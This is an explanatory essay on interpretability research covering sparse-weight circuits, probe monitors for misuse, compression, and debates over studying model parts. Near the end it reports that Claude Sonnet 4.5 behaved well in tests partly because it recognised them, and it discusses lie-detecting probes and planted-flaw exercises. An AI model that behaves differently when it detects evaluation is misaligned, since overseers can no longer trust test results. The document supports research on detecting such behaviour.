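Routing requires researchers to name a function before training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited the number of connections and then examined how functions were arranged in the trained network. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at each point.

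This discourages spreading a concept out. If a neuron's signal occupies ten entries of the residual stream, the neuron needs ten outgoing weights, and every neuron that reads the whole signal needs ten incoming weights. If the signal occupies only one entry, the neuron needs one outgoing weight and each reader needs one incoming weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit whose loss was below a target, fixing every other unit at its average activation. At the same target loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks by construction. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers removed each circuit from the full model,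 leaving the rest intact, and performance fell sharply.

The circuit for closing a string of text is small enough to describe completely. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model does this with 12 nodes, such as neurons and entries of the residual stream, and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP block, a detector neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either type. A classifier neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
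2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string attends to the position where the detector is active and copies the classifier's value from there.
3. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two neurons and the two attention-head channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so even in this network not every part has a single function.

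Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close some long nested lists with only one bracket, because two opening brackets in ten tokens give the same average, 0.2, as one in five. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than good performance on the prompts used to develop it.

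### Are the circuits really smaller and really there?

A circuit may have fewer connections only because the whole network does. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in an image classifier after removing 70 or 90 per cent of its weights and retraining it. The weights became more modular, separating more cleanly into groups with strong internal connections. The circuits for individual image classes contained about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, than before. But they had slightly more nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 per cent of the network's nodes, and shared at least as many nodes with other classes as before.

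Gao's figure of 16 also counts connections, so the same doubt applies to it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely resolves that doubt by counting nodes instead. He trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Training with few connections from the start therefore seems to have an effect that removing them afterwards doesn't, although Zhang's networks were also much less sparse than Gao's.

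Drori also found that the search can return circuits the model doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she". The search removes nodes so that the remaining ones give the required answers, and the remaining nodes can then interact in ways that never occur in the intact model. Some nodes in his circuits responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

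In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. Drori ran the search using only sentences that named a man and a woman, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits seem to have used this shortcut, since they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model completed 81 per cent of those sentences correctly.

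Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. He also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but he suspects it made them less faithful. For the circuits they worked through by hand, Gao and colleagues also confirmed the roles of individual nodes with patching. They accept that their circuits would not pass a stricter test that replaces activations outside the circuit with varied values from ordinary text.

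### What single weights do

A weight may matter in situations that have nothing to do with the task used to find a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tried to explain single weights across ordinary text:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those passages to a language model, which writes about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".
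3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and measure how much of the lost performance returns each time.

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 90 per cent. Restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.0009, a recovery of 10 per cent. The rule's score is the smaller of the first recovery and 100 per cent minus the second. Here both are 90 per cent, so the score is 90 per cent. A rule passes if it scores at least 75 per cent and applies to no more than half of the text. In the strictest test, it must also pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

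| Model | Non-zero weights explained, original text | Non-zero weights explained, strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent, which is higher than the strictest results. The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule.

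Most weights failed even in the sparse models. The rules mainly concern one word or its neighbours, so a weight that matters only inside a quotation, for example, would fail even if its role were simple. A passing rule predicts only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Individual weights in the dense models rarely had large effects, as one would expect if many weights share each job.

### From localized models to ordinary ones

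These experiments show that functions are distributed across a network partly because of how it is ordinarily trained. The same kinds of network can learn the same material in a more localized form if training rewards or enforces it. But in every case, localization made the models worse or made them take more resources to train, which fits the mathematical results on the benefits of sharing. So ordinary training probably spreads functions out in part because this makes better use of the weights.

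For the same reason, a localized model may not show how an ordinary one works. In the two-weight network, someone who studied only the masked version would conclude that *w₁* produces the whole output, which is false of the ordinary version. Sparse and dense transformers show some signs of similarity. The same tokens are hard for both to predict, and long lists cause errors in both. But different mechanisms could produce the same mistakes.

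Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges, which are maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. They started with a trained dense model, then trained a sparse model and the bridges together. They trained the two so that translations would be accurate and so that mixed runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other, would match the dense model's predictions. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

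This shows that the bridge can find a direction that controls the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model normally uses that direction or computes the answer with the same circuit. Ordinary models may also be less tangled than the results for single weights suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's processing as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do.

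### Cost and scale

Computation is the main obstacle to using sparse transformers at the scale of the largest models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights waste most of that capacity. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close even on specialised hardware. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way or to interpret existing ones fully. They have also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, or to use bridges to study one important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception.

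Selective gradient masking needs little extra computation by comparison, so that would probably not rule it out for a large model. It is less clear whether the separation would hold. Leakage fell steadily as Shilov and colleagues increased the size of their models, but only from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and they measured it on two languages that are easy to tell apart. Their largest model had 254 million parameters, Cloud's had 0.7 billion and LACUNA's about 7 billion, all far smaller than frontier models. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss on biology articles instead of testing for dangerous abilities, because their models were too small for such a test to be meaningful. Biology made up roughly 4 per cent of their training text. Dangerous knowledge probably makes up much less, and it may depend on general science that the developers want the model to keep.

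## Which questions about physical parts remain useful

The networks with functions in known places are all far smaller than the models people use every day, so anyone who runs a large model has to ask about parts that do many jobs at once. He et al. use the example of deception, asking whether a model represents the truth and the intention to deceive in particular parts or throughout the network. The answer depends on the units and intervention chosen, and on how small a group of units has to be to count as "particular parts". A company that wants to catch its model lying can ask a narrower question, such as whether a probe on one layer flags 90 per cent of known lies while raising a false alarm on fewer than one in a thousand honest answers. It can test this even if thousands of neurons contribute to every lie.

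### Where can the information be read?

Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs became much longer. New designs solved this problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns or attackers who adapt to the monitor. These findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

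In a long text, a simple probe can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe scores every token, and only 50 tokens out of 100,000 concern an attack. If the monitor averages the scores, those 50 tokens barely affect the result. If it takes the highest score instead, and each harmless token has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, a harmless text of this length triggers one about 63 per cent of the time.

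Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. A probe adds little compute because the model has already computed the activations that the probe uses. If the classifier checks only the 2 per cent of conversations that a probe flags, it needs a fiftieth of the compute it would take to check them all.

A monitor only requires information to be located in the representational sense. The neuron in the earlier example that tracked the answer "Paris" but barely affected it would make a good monitor for that answer. It would fail if it stopped tracking the answer on some kind of input, so the monitor has to be tested on inputs unlike those used to train the probe.

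### What can be removed or rounded?

Engineers make models cheaper to run by pruning them (deleting weights or units) and quantizing them (storing each number with fewer digits). They need to know what these changes break, and redundancy helps them because it can limit the damage.

A few weights can need special treatment when a network's weights are rounded. One simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, multiplied by a step size that a group of weights shares. If every weight in the group lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a step of about 0.014 covers them all. If the group also contains a weight of 2, the step has to grow to about 0.29, and all the small weights round to zero. Keeping the small step instead would cut the large weight from 2 to 0.1. Storing the large weight separately at full precision avoids both problems, and Yu and colleagues found that protecting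 super weights this way made simple rounding work much better.

Engineers should test a compressed model in more than one way. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, and the model could no longer write but still answered most four-choice science questions correctly. A company that tested its compressed model only on multiple-choice questions might not notice this kind of damage.

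### Which abilities share parts, and does the answer last?

An engineer who changes one ability wants to know which others will change with it. Suppose removing the units that matter most for arithmetic lowers a model's arithmetic score by 30 points, its programming score by 20 and its poetry-writing score by 1, while removing the same number of random units lowers each score by 1. Arithmetic and programming then depend on some of the same units, whether or not either ability is confined to one part of the network. In 2026, Qian and colleagues applied this idea to unlearning with their score that penalises weights for predicted damage to other knowledge.

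All such findings describe one set of weights, and further training changes the weights. If the direction that represents a property turns by 60 degrees, a probe fixed on the old direction picks up only half the signal. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that using a circuit located before fine-tuning to choose which weights to train worked no better than choosing them at random. The company with the lie detector should therefore keep its labelled examples and repeat the test after every update. Researchers who erase knowledge from a network test the erasure by training the network further and checking how quickly the knowledge comes back.

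### How distributed is it?

The processing for a task can be localized or distributed to varying degrees, which an experimenter can show with a curve. She ranks the units by importance for the task, removes them in that order, and plots the performance lost against the share of units removed. She then plots a second curve for units removed at random.

The table gives such curves for three invented networks of 1,000 units. In the concentrated network, each of 20 units contributes 4 per cent of the performance, and the other 980 share the remaining 20 per cent equally. In the even network, every unit contributes 0.1 per cent. In the redundant network, any one of 20 units is enough for full performance.

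| Units removed | Concentrated, ranked | Concentrated, random | Even, any order | Redundant, ranked | Redundant, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% lost | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 80% | 2% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The even network loses performance in proportion to the number of units removed, and ranking them makes no difference. In the concentrated network, only the ranked curve rises steeply. The share of units whose removal halves performance summarises each ranked curve. It is 1.3 per cent for the concentrated network, 2 per cent for the redundant one and 50 per cent for the even one.

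The redundant column applies only if the experimenter already knows which 20 units to remove. If she ranks units by how much damage removing each one alone causes, all 1,000 score zero and the ranking is no better than chance. A better ranking could make a measured curve steeper, so the curve gives only a lower bound on how concentrated the function is.

She should also rank the units on one set of prompts and measure the loss on another. Some of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons will look important on any small set of prompts by chance, so measuring the loss on the same prompts would overstate how much damage removing them does in general.

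The experimenter also needs curves for other tasks, because units that give a steep curve on one task may serve others too, as super weights do. The curve also depends on the choice of units. If a property lies along a direction to which all 3,072 neurons of a layer contribute equally, removing neurons can give a proportional curve, while removing that one direction eliminates the property at once. Removing one direction is therefore not an intervention of the same size as removing one neuron.

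### What a claim about location has to state

A claim that some parts are responsible for something is testable if it states five things. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B is an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average accuracy on seven tests |
| Units | Individual weights |
| Budget | One weight out of about 7 billion |
| Intervention | Set it to zero |
| Control | Set 7,000 other very large weights to zero |

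Accuracy halved, but it barely changed in the control. Changing any row gives a different claim, which may be false even if this one is true. Claims about probes and edits need the same five items, but the intervention is reading the activations for a probe and changing the weights for an edit.

Stating the settings doesn't help much if another competent analyst would have chosen different ones and reached the opposite conclusion. Mahale proposes a rule for circuits that companies might cite in regulatory filings:

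1. List every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each.
2. Publish fixed code that turns a circuit into a statement.
3. Run all the combinations and find the share that gives the most common statement.
4. Accept the statement only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement.
5. Report the share, the rate of disagreement between pairs, and how many combinations produced no circuit.

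With a generous α of 0.2, at least 80 per cent of the combinations would have to agree. For GPT-2 small's choice of names, only 41.1 per cent agreed on the most common statement. Standardising the metric used to evaluate circuits, the most influential setting, reduced disagreement between pairs only from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent.

Agreement alone is too weak a test. In Mahale's results, all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also agreed with one another, because a circuit that large touches every head and MLP block in the model. A statement could therefore pass the rule even if an analyst would reach it by picking connections at random. Requiring the circuits to agree more than random ones of the same size would fix this. Mahale's circuits pass this test on average, with 27.5 per cent disagreement compared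 with 42.3 per cent for random circuits.

Which statement is most common also depends on which combinations are counted. More than half of Mahale's combinations produced no circuit. One of the four metrics lost 0.3 per cent of its combinations and another lost 77.9 per cent, so a single metric supplied 52 per cent of the remaining circuits. Giving each metric equal weight could change the most common statement's share.

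### When the hardware changes the answer

Some questions are about the chips rather than the neurons. For example, a model that always picks the token with the highest score can still give two different answers to the same prompt because of the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of an addition can then change its result:

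(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0.

In the standard 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so −10²⁰ + 1 rounds back to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. Language models mostly use shorter formats, where this happens with much smaller numbers. Just above 256, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only even numbers, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 and 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips often keep running totals in a longer format, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

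To compute one neuron's activation, a chip adds hundreds or thousands of products. It can split them into groups, sum the groups in parallel and combine the totals. How it splits them can depend on how many prompts it is processing together. A company that serves a model to the public batches requests that arrive at about the same time, because this uses the chips more efficiently. The number of other people using the service can therefore affect the last digits of the scores for your prompt.

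This usually makes no difference to the text, but it can when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 15.01 and 15.03 both round to 15, and a tiny change earlier in the calculation can put either token ahead. The rest of the answer then depends on which token the model picked. If each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing in this way, about 39 per cent of 500-token answers would differ somewhere.

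No neuron or circuit explains why the two answers differ, because the weights and the prompt were the same both times. An engineer can find where the difference starts by running the prompt alone and in a batch, then comparing the activations layer by layer. She can remove this source of variation by making every operation add its numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, although this may slow the model down.

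Rounding also limits how small an effect an ablation can detect. Before attributing a small change in the score to a missing weight, a researcher should run the intact model several times with different batch sizes. If the score varies as much across those runs, the measured effect could be due to rounding.

### Three views of what to study

Researchers also disagree about how much effort should go into studying parts. In *bottom-up* work, they start from neurons or other small components and try to build up an explanation of what the model does. In *top-down* work, they start from a property of the whole model, such as honesty, and look for patterns of activity associated with it.

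Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue for working from the top down. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. An explanation that short has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

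Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In one well-known study, researchers took months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on the whole effort as "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which they say has already helped make models more honest and harder to attack, in work they took part in. They would consider it a success to be able to set a safety objective, then check and enforce it directly on a model's representations without tracing the individual steps.

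The compression argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing a string of text has nine connections and can be described in a paragraph, although it comes from a specially trained network. The argument about unusual cases holds up better, since the circuits that Rai and colleagues and Drori found often failed when the task changed a little. Another argument is that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, so studying single components must teach us little. But self-repair can produce the same result even if the missing layer mattered in the intact model.

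Google DeepMind's interpretability team had pursued complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team explained that it had changed course because it was disappointed with its own progress and other people's. It listed superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders among the obstacles, and said that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools.

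The team now starts from a safety goal, picks a "proxy task" that stands in for it on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

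In this view, success means better performance on proxy tasks, and Google DeepMind wants to judge reverse engineering by the same standard instead of by how accurately it reconstructs activations. The team acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well on a test made of such cases but miss more careful deception. Interpreting the Sonnet result also requires ruling out side effects, since disturbing a model's activations might make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Subtracting a random direction of the same size is one suitable control.

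Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps.

Anthropic has been the most optimistic about detailed reverse engineering. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by its chief executive, Amodei, compares the goal to an MRI scan, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a finished model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. He thinks developers need to look inside because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive. He bet that such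 a checkup would be possible within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. A month earlier, his colleague Joshua Batson had told Fortune (2025) that in "another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people think. Batson gave no way to measure that, whereas researchers can at least test whether a checkup finds problems.

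Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their side, because an MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. The two sides' methods also differ less than their slogans do. Anthropic's graphs of Claude trace latents, which are patterns across many neurons, and its Jacobian lens starts from the words a model is about to produce. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether it is worth working out how one pattern leads to the next.

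The best reason to study a network's parts is that it may have problems nobody has thought of. To build a probe or a steering direction for deception, researchers need examples of deception. They have no examples of a fault they haven't imagined, so they need a method that finds candidates without a predefined target. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for this purpose, though it would rather build a dataset when the target is already known. The search is difficult because there are so many features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may have a billion, so someone still has to notice the one that matters.

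One way to test this is to plant flaws in models. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but they might have succeeded without them. A better test would give comparable teams the same model and the same amount of time, but let only half of them look inside it. No team would be told what kind of flaw to expect. The same setup could compare circuit tracing with the methods Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which read broader patterns.
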